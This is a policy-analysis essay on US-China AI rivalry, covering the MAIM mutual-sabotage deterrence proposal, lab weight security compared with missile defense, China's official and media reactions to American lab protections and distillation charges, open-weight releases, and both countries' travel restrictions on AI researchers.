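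A commenter defending the proposal under a critical article went further and suggested that stealing weights is itself arguably a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. The commenter also said that mutual vulnerability could erode if, among other developments, projects became harder to spy on or steal from. On this view, even ordinary protection of weights could be destabilizing if it became good enough.

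A supporter of MAIM might want labs to stop criminals and terrorists but remain vulnerable to a superpower's spies. That would mean reaching level 3 or 4 on RAND's scale, but not level 5. But any other intelligence service could also exploit a weakness left for China's if it found it, and states could pass stolen weights on. It would be safer to close the weakness and give rivals information about dangerous projects by some agreed means. Hendrycks and Khoja favor transparency and inspections, but expect states to accept them only once the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to.

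Physical resilience is harder to judge. Frelinger and Mueller, who favor a more resilient AI industry, draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Their model is closer to a hardened missile silo than to a missile shield, and hardened silos give both sides less reason to fire first.

A protected data center can resemble a missile silo or a missile shield, depending on what its owner could do with the finished AI system. Spare capacity that lets hospitals and banks keep using AI after an attack threatens nobody, while a bunker that lets a country complete a system able to disarm its rivals is much closer to a shield. But the same backup power and spare chips could serve either purpose.

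### The critics of MAIM

One objection is that the threat might not deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND assessment of the proposal, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that stopping one's own project is about as bad as having a rival destroy it, since the program is lost either way. A determined state might therefore as well continue and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage and report that David Abecassis makes a similar argument.

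Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 1,000 points and the project costs 50. The penalty is any further harm from successful sabotage, such as ruined data centers or a wider confrontation.

| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Penalty | Average gain | Average cost | Does the state race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| 90% | 200 | 100 | 230 | No |
| 60%, because the state has hardened its data centers | 200 | 400 | 170 | Yes |

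With no penalty, even a 90 percent chance of losing the project does not deter the state. Adding a penalty does, but hardening can undo that deterrence. The table also assumes that a state values superintelligence at a fixed sum, but a government that believes its survival is at stake might accept almost any odds.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state from racing. Threats would make the most dangerous methods less attractive, and a racing state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it hardened its project anyway and refused all demands for transparency, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

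This last step is the weakest part of the reply. A security seeker that had just been sabotaged several times would also harden its data centers, and it might refuse inspections for fear of helping the next attacker. If its rival treated those precautions as proof of aggression, the exchange would follow the spiral model closely.

A second group of objections concerns information. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks the clear red lines, reliable warning and shared understanding of the rules that nuclear deterrence has. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which may seem worth a war. Rehman and his colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Abecassis worries instead that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

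Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line and that most projections have it lasting months or years. They add that deterrence can work with vague limits. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear reply, and nobody has taken the grid down. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a recursion could begin inside a company's data center without any outward sign. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that any race to superintelligence risks mistaken attacks, with or without MAIM.

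Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that sabotage would work reliably or that states would dare to try it. A company could rebuild a damaged data center or move its training elsewhere. In 2018 the United States suggested that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might decide that sabotage was too risky. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or on knowing who carried out an attack, because its purpose is to stop a project. They compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. But unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the objection about escalation is stronger than the one about attribution.

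The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of an attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence. Both descriptions could be accurate, but a government would have to decide which project counted as an attempt at domination from the limited evidence that spies could provide.

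The alternatives also carry risks. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its AI projects, conceals their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky but say it preserves the option of "decisive US victory". To a Chinese reader, that phrase would confirm the worst interpretation of hardening. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, instead proposes combining resilience, mutual restraint and assurance. This would address both vulnerability and fear, but the rival would have to be able to see the restraint as well as the resilience.

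### How far the comparison goes

Critics of nuclear comparisons usually object that AI has many civilian uses, is hard to detect and comes mostly from private companies. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and argues that such differences can be informative because they help explain why a nuclear policy would not transfer to AI.

The comparison with missile defense works best for measures taken in combination. Planners respond to what a defense might become, so a small missile shield matters little until a rival imagines it alongside a first strike. The same is true of a guarded lab when a rival imagines it as part of a drive for dominance. The Soviet record also suggests that a rival may prefer a cheap way around a defense to building its own. For AI, that could mean more distillation, more recruitment of insiders or preparations for sabotage.

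Missile defense is a weaker precedent when it comes to what the defense takes away from a rival. A missile shield threatens the retaliatory force that a country relies on for survival, whereas lab security takes away the chance to steal a model. Without that chance, China would still have its nuclear weapons, its own labs and its open-weight models. Companies would also need protection from criminals even if no rival state existed. Treaty negotiators could count interceptors and limit each side to 100, but encryption and staff screening have no comparable unit.

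Timing is another difference. Interceptors add to a country's military power as soon as they work. Lab security cannot stop missiles, and today's models could not disarm a nuclear-armed state, so the comparison mostly concerns what a lab might build later. If a lab came close to building a system that could find hidden missile launchers or make a missile shield reliable, its guards would be protecting part of a first-strike capability, even if its security measures had not changed.

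## How China has responded to the protection of American labs

Soviet leaders denounced Star Wars immediately but did little about it at first, so China's statements about American lab protection may also differ from what Chinese officials and companies have done. The three views predict different Chinese responses.

| View | Words to expect | Conduct to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening looks like a bid for dominance | Charges that the United States seeks hegemony | Matching closure: Chinese labs publish less and the state guards them more |
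| Weak security invites theft | Denials | Probing where American guards are weak, retreat where they are strong |
| China has its own reasons | Whatever suits domestic policy at the time | Policy that follows domestic plans, however American labs protect themselves |

Public statements by Chinese companies and officials are weaker evidence than China's actions. Companies deny theft whether or not they committed it, and Chinese officials accuse the United States of hegemony on many subjects besides AI.

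### What officials have said

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by Chinese entities from using its services, wherever those companies operate. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said he was not familiar with the specifics but objected in general terms to countries politicizing technology and using it as a weapon, according to CGTN's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* (2025).

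Official Chinese comment on the American directives of June 2026 is hard to find. On June 5, three days after Trump's executive order, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI "should not be owned by major countries". But the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026), shows that she was answering a question about Western media coverage of an AI race.

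The US order of June 12 closed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). On June 17, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", but he was answering a question about the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, and nobody mentioned Anthropic (ministry transcript, 2026). A trade bulletin from the city of Shenzhen (2026) did list the order that month among American trade measures. Neither response shows that the order alarmed Beijing.

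China responded much more sharply to the distillation charges. On September 8 American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to the ministry's transcript of September 9 (2026), Mao credited China's progress to self-reliance and asked Washington to stop "leveling false allegations". Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) also reports her saying that she had not read the agencies' reports, a remark the official transcript omits.

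The Commerce Ministry went further the same day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the accusations another proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but it also offered constructive talks. The spiral view predicts such language, but the ministry was responding to an accusation and a threat of sanctions, not to tighter security at the labs.

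The Commerce Ministry also pointed out that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. This may be why AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that each country has accused the other of stealing AI capabilities. AFP gives no example of a Chinese accusation, and the ministry's remark is hardly one, since the ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice and was therefore complaining about double standards. The American charge of theft is much more explicit than anything in these Chinese statements.

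### Scholars and state media

Chinese scholars have written more about motives. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar who called distillation a common technique, argued in April that American AI companies now help decide who gets access to advanced technology. She says they still compete in the market but also serve partly as instruments of national strategy. She thinks slowing competitors has become as important to Washington as staying ahead, and she warns against letting security be used to exclude others.

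Xiao believes that the United States uses security to hold others back. She describes harm mainly to latecomers, especially developing countries that would have to depend on a few companies and accept their rules. She doesn't suggest that the labs are hiding preparations for an attack, and she asks for a balance between security and openness.

Two Fudan University scholars, Yao Xu and Guo Borui, saw less coordination between the labs and the state in the June order. Writing three days after it, they concluded in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) that Anthropic's safety proposals also served its commercial interests, since mandatory tests would burden smaller competitors more. They thought the company had tried to repair its relations with the Trump administration by supporting American strategy toward China. The government then imposed an order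 so broad that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In their view, a company that ties itself to national strategy may be harmed by doing so.

Some Chinese specialists know the argument that hardening labs could upset a balance in which the United States and China can each sabotage the other's AI development. In June, a digest from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS, 2026) summarized a RAND paper by Philip Root on the AGI race. In Root's model, both countries have reasons to sabotage each other's AI development, and cooperation becomes possible once they see that misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology could ruin them both. The digest introduced its readers to the idea, but a summary does not show that the center agrees with it.

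State media have been more combative, and often more dismissive than frightened. After Anthropic banned Chinese-owned customers, the state-run Science and Technology Daily published *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry* (Liang and Hu, 2025). Liang and Hu wrote that forward-looking Chinese companies would not stake their future on American AI, and that most American models are closed in order to keep "a unilateral technological advantage". The second claim comes closest to the first steps of the spiral, in which a rival takes secrecy as a sign of ambition. But Liang and Hu expected secrecy to slow American progress, which is a reason for Beijing to feel relieved.

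In China Daily, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the June order to Cold War tactics and called such restrictions "naive and futile". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who attributed the distillation charges to "technological hegemony anxiety" and said Anthropic was kicking away the ladder. Chinese outlets had already openly gloated over Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, according to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026).

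On August 30, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, set conditions for AI talks with Washington. Its post bears most directly on whether Beijing distinguishes American efforts to protect labs from American ambition. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account often signals official thinking. The post called for all participants to jointly draw a clear distinction between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition". It also called for proof that American companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

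The post came less than four weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, so it was partly a bargaining position. Still, its writer assumed that some American security concerns are genuine. The demand for disclosure and audits also suggests that Beijing wants to know more about American labs, as one would expect if their secrecy made it uneasy.

All of these complaints concern exclusion, accusations or closed models. None is about a lab encrypting its weights, guarding its buildings or limiting outgoing data. Perhaps Chinese officials see those measures as ordinary, or see no advantage in complaining about measures that prevent theft.

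### Open weights after the June directives

Beijing has let Chinese labs publish their model weights, though stopping them would have been a first step toward matching American secrecy. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who edits DigiChina, notes that the government has the legal and other means to stop the releases. He infers that officials did not consider the releases an unacceptable risk.

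The releases continued after the June order. Within days Zhipu published GLM-5.2, which matched the agentic abilities of some leading American models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and within a day it had passed Fable 5 on a well-known coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model (The Wire China, 2026).

The day after Kimi K3 appeared, Xi urged the World AI Conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. Webster points out that Xi then turned to security and control, and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control, although many listeners took his support for open source as an unreserved endorsement of open weights. The phrase Xi used for open source also appears in the 2017 AI plan. Chinese support for openness is therefore older than the American measures, as we would expect if the independent-drive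 view is right, although in 2017 the phrase could not have meant publishing the weights of large language models.

China's openness might reflect confidence. Webster suspects that Chinese officials trust their control of the country's internet and expect American labs, which he estimates are about six months ahead, to run into new dangers first. The officials would then have time to block a Chinese release.

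Releasing open weights also helps Chinese startups commercially. Publishing a strong model attracts attention, investors and recruits. The startups have few advanced chips, so they struggle to serve many users while training the next model. Open weights let customers run the published model on their own machines.

Alibaba's choices support the commercial explanation. Its large cloud business lets it serve more users itself and profit from them. It kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, then returned to open weights with Qwen 3.8 while seeking a share of revenue from outside companies that host the model. Webster thinks the closed release was most likely for business reasons. Moonshot, a startup without a cloud business of that size, published Kimi K3 openly.

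Chinese policy seems to allow companies to release their models openly but not require it, since Alibaba kept a leading model closed in the same year that Xi praised open source.

American protection may even have encouraged Chinese companies to open up their models rather than restrict them. In June, Gordon (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the order could greatly increase the use of open models, including Chinese ones. A foreign business that has suddenly lost access to a model has good reason to prefer one it can download and keep.

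Published models do not show what Chinese labs keep private. The security specialist Alex Stamos told Axios that the labs may have very good systems they have not released. A government that wanted to match American secrecy could allow public releases to continue while running a more ambitious project in secret.

### The regulator's inquiry

The Chinese authorities may also have begun to guard their own AI sector more closely, partly because of a report by the American lab Anthropic. In the report, released on September 10, Anthropic said that seven Chinese labs had relayed their customers' requests through Claude to harvest its answers. Twelve days later, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing unnamed sources, that China's internet regulator was investigating two of those labs.

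*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) adds that the regulator summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. It had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) wrote that officials had visited both companies' offices, fearing that military, police and business data had reached the United States. The Israeli news site Ynet (2026) reported that officials were also asking whether the companies had broken Chinese law on data transfers. Stan's outlet, The Next Web, said it had not independently verified the report of the inquiry, and Sputnik attributes its account to Western technology media. The inquiry is plausible, but its details rest largely on The Information's unnamed sources.

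If the report is accurate, the regulator's main worry was data leaving China. Alibaba accounted for about four-fifths of the traffic that Anthropic described, yet the regulator did not focus on Alibaba, which would be odd if the regulator were trying to stop distillation. Any government might take a similar protective step after learning that sensitive data had gone abroad.

Anthropic and the regulator would also both benefit if Chinese companies stopped forwarding users' questions to Claude. This shared interest is narrow, because a company could still distill Claude using questions it wrote itself.

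*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. China also tightened its exit rules in September. Both steps could be part of an effort to close off Chinese AI in response to American protection, but a government worried about dangerous AI or about losing its own technology would do the same.

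### Probing and retreat

The evidence supports the theft view's claim about probing better than its claim about retreat. After Anthropic's 2025 ban, the traffic it attributes to Chinese labs continued through fraudulent accounts, and the September 2026 report describes campaigns found as late as that summer. Alibaba's campaign ran into July, although the accusation against the company had become public in June. This evidence suggests that Chinese labs kept using paid customer access, the route that American companies guard least well.

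The June order may have followed a more serious intrusion. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) cites a Semafor report that officials imposed the order "partly over suspicions" that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. That claim comes from one unnamed person, and the article presents it as unconfirmed.

Nobody has shown that Chinese labs gave up where defenses were strong. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*, cites experts who expected Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 to make work harder for Chinese labs. But Anthropic withdrew part of its enforcement plan after researchers protested, and about two days later the government's order cut off everyone, so the limits were never properly tested.

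The probing also does not reveal Beijing's aims. The American agencies said in September that the Chinese government may have known of the distillation, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered the distillation.

### How much the words reveal

The Foreign Ministry's replies are almost formulaic. Guo in September 2025 and Lin in June 2026 answered different questions with nearly the same words about politicizing and weaponizing technology. Guo did not know the details of the measure he was asked about, and Mao had not read the reports she rejected.

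Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst sees a 50 percent chance that American lab security has alarmed Beijing. If the ministry would use the formula 95 percent of the time when Beijing is alarmed and 90 percent of the time when it is calm, hearing the formula raises the analyst's estimate only to 51 percent.

Continued open releases are stronger evidence about whether the Chinese government is alarmed. If an alarmed government would allow them 30 percent of the time and a calm one 80 percent, observing them lowers the estimated probability of alarm to 27 percent. But the 30 percent figure may be too low. Chinese labs are behind, so publishing a model gives American competitors little they don't already have, and even an alarmed government might let startups keep a business strategy that works. If an alarmed government would allow open releases 60 percent of the time, the estimate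 falls only to 43 percent.

The independent-drive view therefore fits the public record best, mainly because open releases continued through the summer and the main exception has a business explanation. The theft view's prediction of probing was correct, but its prediction of retreat has not been tested. The spiral view correctly predicted the vocabulary, but there is little sign so far of the matching closure it also predicted. Six months is a short time for a change in national policy to become visible.

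Several kinds of record could change this assessment. American companies could compare suspicious traffic before and after each time they tightened their protections, to see whether it stopped or moved to a less guarded competitor. The regulator's findings would show whether it objected to the copying as well as the data leaks. Alibaba's internal papers on Qwen 3.6 could confirm that it kept the most powerful version closed for business reasons. The instructions Beijing gave its intelligence services before and after June 2026 would be the most valuable record, because they would show whether Chinese spies changed what they were looking for as American labs became better protected.

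## Travel and contact restrictions on AI researchers in both countries

Chinese labs kept publishing their models in 2026, but some of the people who build them found it harder to leave the country. If American lab protection has led China to adopt similar restrictions, travel rules are the most likely place to find them. The United States also restricts Chinese researchers, and its main rule predates ChatGPT.

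| Date | Country | Step | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | US | Proclamation 10043 keeps out some Chinese graduate students and researchers | Presidential order |
| January 2025 | US | Government staff in China may not have relationships with Chinese citizens | Internal staff rule |
| February–March 2025 | China | Officials advise AI leaders against US travel; DeepSeek's parent reportedly holds passports | Informal advice; employer's measure |
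| April 2025 | US | Nuclear weapons laboratories close to most Chinese citizens | Act of Congress |
| May 2025 | US | State Department announces visa revocations for Chinese students | Policy statement, soon softened |
| September 2025 | US | New H-1B work visas for applicants abroad cost employers $100,000 | Presidential order |
| March 2026 | China | Manus's chief executive reportedly may not leave | Unpublished decision |
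| April 2026 | China | Planners order the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus | Investment security order |
| By May 2026 | China | Some private-sector AI experts need approval to travel | Unpublished instructions |
| June 2026 | US | Export controls bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | Export control order |
| September 15, 2026 | China | New grounds for exit bans take effect | State Council regulation |
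| September 2026 | China | Some experts' spouses and children need approval too | Unpublished instructions |

### From advice to approval in China

At the end of February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, relayed two fears behind the advice: that travelers might reveal how far China had got, and that American authorities might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* gives a precedent for the second fear. Canadian police arrested the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou in 2018 at American request. Those who still traveled had to give a detailed report of their contacts when they returned. GZERO Media's *China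 warns AI executives over US travel* describes warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, but no official ban.

Reports about DeepSeek followed in March. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* said that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had taken the passports of key research staff, and presented this as part of a government clampdown. But according to The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government gave the instruction, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it covered. The episode is weak evidence of state policy, since a hedge fund has its own reasons to guard secrets.

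By May 2026, Chinese government agencies had begun to require people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before traveling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Beijing had long controlled the travel of state company executives, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics. It was now extending these controls to private firms, where much of China's AI talent works.

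On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the approval rule also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. According to a summary of the report by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), the rule was not a blanket ban, it was unclear whether the relatives of every restricted expert were covered, and Beijing plans to add more people over time. The approval rules are known only through unnamed sources, and no published text sets out who must apply or on what grounds officials may refuse.

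### The forced reversal of the Manus sale

Manus, the company whose sale seems to have alarmed Beijing most, was not a frontier AI lab. It made an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports, and at its launch in March 2025 the agent ran partly on Anthropic's Claude. The startup had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. That summer it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it in late December.

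Chinese officials announced in January that they would examine whether Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus complied with Chinese rules, according to CGTN (2026). In March they reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told all parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement did not name Meta, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*.

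The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a specific legal entity. Moving the company to Singapore therefore had not put it beyond the order's reach, since its founders and technology came from China. In June, its early investors, including the Chinese technology group Tencent, planned to buy it back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By early September, it was independent again under its founders (TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026)).

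Because Manus relied on other companies' models, Beijing had few model weights to protect. Meta was buying a product and a team that knew how to build agents. To keep such a team, a government has to control where its members go. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site recounting Bloomberg's September report, the sale had increased officials' fears of losing technology and talent.

### What the September rules allow

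The exit rules of September 15 are the only Chinese step on travel with a published legal text. Article 4, in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives three grounds for stopping a citizen from leaving:

- The authorities have detained the person for document fraud or an illegal border crossing. The ban lasts six months to three years.
- The person has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests. The ban again lasts six months to three years, counted from their return.
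- The person has violated export control, technology trade "or other regulations" in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The text sets no time limit.

Under Article 6, officials must give the person written reasons for the ban and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A researcher accused of leaking AI secrets could easily fall under that exception and learn of the ban only at the airport.

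Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval and that officials may not stop someone solely because of their job or employer. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese center for trade security, reads Article 4 more broadly, as a clear legal basis for bans on anyone who may threaten national security, even if they have not violated a specific rule. The wording of the technology clause supports Song and Guan's reading, because it requires a violation. But they also note that China's main exit and entry law, in force since 2013, already provided a basis for such restrictions, so the narrower reading protects researchers less than it seems to.

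The approval system that Bloomberg described, by contrast, applies to people because of the work they do, even if no one has accused them of anything. It was in place months before the regulation, so it must rest on the older law, on pressure through employers or on unpublished official instructions. The new regulation adds a penalty for those who break technology rules, but the approval system probably affects more trips.

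Chinese officials told reporters that the regulation mainly filled gaps in three areas: the safety of Chinese travelers, the entry of foreigners, and the agencies that handle travel documents. Outsiders paid more attention to the technology clause. Asia Times interpreted the rules as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how and to discourage tourism to countries such as Japan. The regulation also worried ordinary people. A Beijing resident quoted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) said social media was full of warnings about September 15. According to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), the internet regulator replied that ordinary travelers were not the target. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how China applies its "wide remit" only once there were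 cases.

### What the United States restricts

Proclamation 10043, which Trump signed on May 29, 2020, suspends the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers on student or exchange visas if they have worked, studied or done research at an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", which directs civilian technology to the armed forces. The proclamation exempts undergraduates and does not name the institutions, so applicants may not know in advance whether an old degree disqualifies them. By early September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. Georgetown's CSET later estimated that the rule could block 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year.

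In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with ties to the Communist Party or in critical fields. Two weeks later, after trade talks in London, President Trump said Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. The policy was never stable, though the threat may have frightened applicants.

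Other American rules restrict where Chinese citizens may work and whom officials may meet. Since April 2025, the nuclear weapons laboratories have had to bar citizens of China and a few other countries from non-public areas unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which is why the June 2026 order could cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees. Companies also screen staff voluntarily, as OpenAI did in 2025. The H-1B visa fee, which applies to every nationality, also makes Chinese researchers more expensive to hire.

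The Associated Press reported in April 2025 that Nicholas Burns, the departing US ambassador to China, had banned romantic or sexual relationships with Chinese citizens for American government staff in the country, their relatives, and contractors with security clearances. People already in such relationships could ask for an exemption, and those refused had to end the relationship or leave. The ban covers few people and is not aimed at AI researchers, but Washington relies partly on diplomats to understand China.

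Conferences face pressure from both countries. In 2019 the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers because of American sanctions, then lifted the ban within days. In March 2026, new submission rules at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, appeared to exclude many Chinese institutions under American restrictions. Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott. The organizers apologized, called the wording a mistake and limited the rule to institutions on a shorter sanctions list.

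### Whether the restrictions mirror each other

China and the United States mostly restrict different things. China stops its own citizens from leaving because it most fears losing people who know its methods. The United States stops foreigners from entering or from taking certain jobs because it most fears that they might take methods home. American researchers can generally travel to Shanghai without permission, and China has introduced a visa for foreign scientists and offered them generous grants.

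The United States has also published more legal texts setting out its rules, although its consular officers explain little when they refuse a visa. A Chinese researcher invited to California may need both Beijing's permission to leave and Washington's permission to enter. If each government approved 80 percent of such trips, and their decisions were independent, only 64 percent would go ahead.

The US relationship ban resembles Chinese practice more closely, since Chinese ministries already forbade many of their own staff to have relationships with foreigners. Americans with security clearances must also report private foreign travel and usually get approval first. If AI labs put more of their staff through clearance, as some advocates of tighter security want, those researchers would face travel rules like China's, though as a condition of a job they chose.

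Similar rules can still have separate causes.

| Step | What officials reportedly or publicly cited | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2025 travel advice | Leaks and possible American arrests | DeepSeek's sudden success, plus the memory of Meng's arrest |
| China's 2026 approval rules | Loss of technology and talent to the US | The sale of Manus |
| China's September 2026 regulation | Travelers' safety, foreigners' entry, document agencies | A general overhaul, with technology concerns added |
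| Proclamation 10043 | Chinese acquisition of technology for military use | The same, in a year of worsening relations |
| Visa revocations of 2025 | Party ties and critical fields | Security fears mixed with trade bargaining |

Timing also counts against the idea that American hardening caused the Chinese restrictions. The travel advice came before Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their security in 2025, and the approval rules for private experts came before the American directives of June 2026. The September regulation appeared eight weeks after those directives, but its 19 articles cover subjects ranging from tourist warnings to document agencies, so it was probably in preparation well before June. The extension to relatives is the only Chinese step that came late enough to be a response, and the Manus sale explains it better.

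American conduct did matter, because Chinese officials feared that American companies could buy their startups and that American prosecutors could have their executives arrested. Both fears would remain even if no American lab restricted access. The spiral model still fits in part, since the Chinese government felt threatened and restricted contact, which gave outsiders another reason for suspicion. The dispute over NeurIPS is the clearest case of one side responding to the other, and it ended quickly because the organizers could correct their rule without losing face to a rival state.

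### Researchers and joint papers

For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026), a republished New York Times report. The ratio covers one year, so it can't show whether the restrictions changed anything. It does help explain why the two governments act differently, since China would lose far more researchers than the United States if both kept their borders open, and the United States would lose far more than China if both closed them.

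Most leading Chinese AI researchers already in the United States have stayed. Of 100 top Chinese researchers at American institutions in 2019 whom the Carnegie Endowment tracked, 87 were still at such institutions in 2025. Movement had already slowed before the newest rules. The think tank MacroPolo found that 55 percent of the top AI researchers it tracked worked outside their home country in 2019, and 42 percent in 2022. The pandemic and the growth of good jobs in China each explain part of that fall. More than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked abroad, according to a 2025 study from the Hoover Institution at Stanford.

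Student numbers have fallen further. Chinese enrollment at American colleges and universities fell 29 percent across all subjects, from about 373,000 in the 2019–20 academic year to about 266,000 in 2024–25. More than 11,000 Americans studied in China in the year before the pandemic, but only about 800 were there in early 2024.

Joint papers have held up better. Stanford's AI Index found that AI papers with authors in both countries roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, though growth in 2021 was only 2.1 percent. Wired counted 134 such papers among 4,497 at NeurIPS in 2024 (3.0 percent) and 141 among 5,290 in 2025 (2.7 percent). Travel rules may take time to affect these figures, because researchers who already know each other can keep writing together by video call. A decline would appear first among students who never met a foreign colleague.

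Conference organizers have also had to plan for travel restrictions. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly for researchers who could not get American visas. The site does not help researchers whom the Chinese government won't allow to leave the country.

### The case for restriction and the case against it

Both governments have a reasonable case for restrictions, since researchers carry algorithmic secrets with them when they travel or change jobs. The January 2026 conviction of a former Google engineer showed that insiders do take AI technology to China. For Beijing, Manus showed that a team could build a product in China, move its registration to Singapore and sell itself to an American company within a year. Dylan Loh, another scholar in Singapore, told AFP that the September rules "send a message" that China will act to prevent leaks.

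Restrictions can also protect researchers. A traveler who carries no secrets is a poor target for a foreign intelligence service, and officials who advise against a trip may spare an executive from arrest. Protection is a much less convincing reason for rules on spouses and children, who have no secrets to leak. Those rules more obviously serve to give the traveler a reason to come home.

The restrictions work best when they cover only the few people with recent knowledge of unreleased models, and the harm grows quickly when governments extend them to others. Yaqiu Wang argues in ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* (2025) that Chinese espionage is a real threat but does not justify persecuting Chinese scientists. Many of them come to the United States to escape censorship, corrupt grant-making and compulsory political classes. A Stanford research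 brief found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent after the Justice Department began its "China Initiative" against economic espionage in 2018, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The Initiative was meant to keep knowledge out of China, but if it caused much of that increase, it also led experienced scientists to move there.

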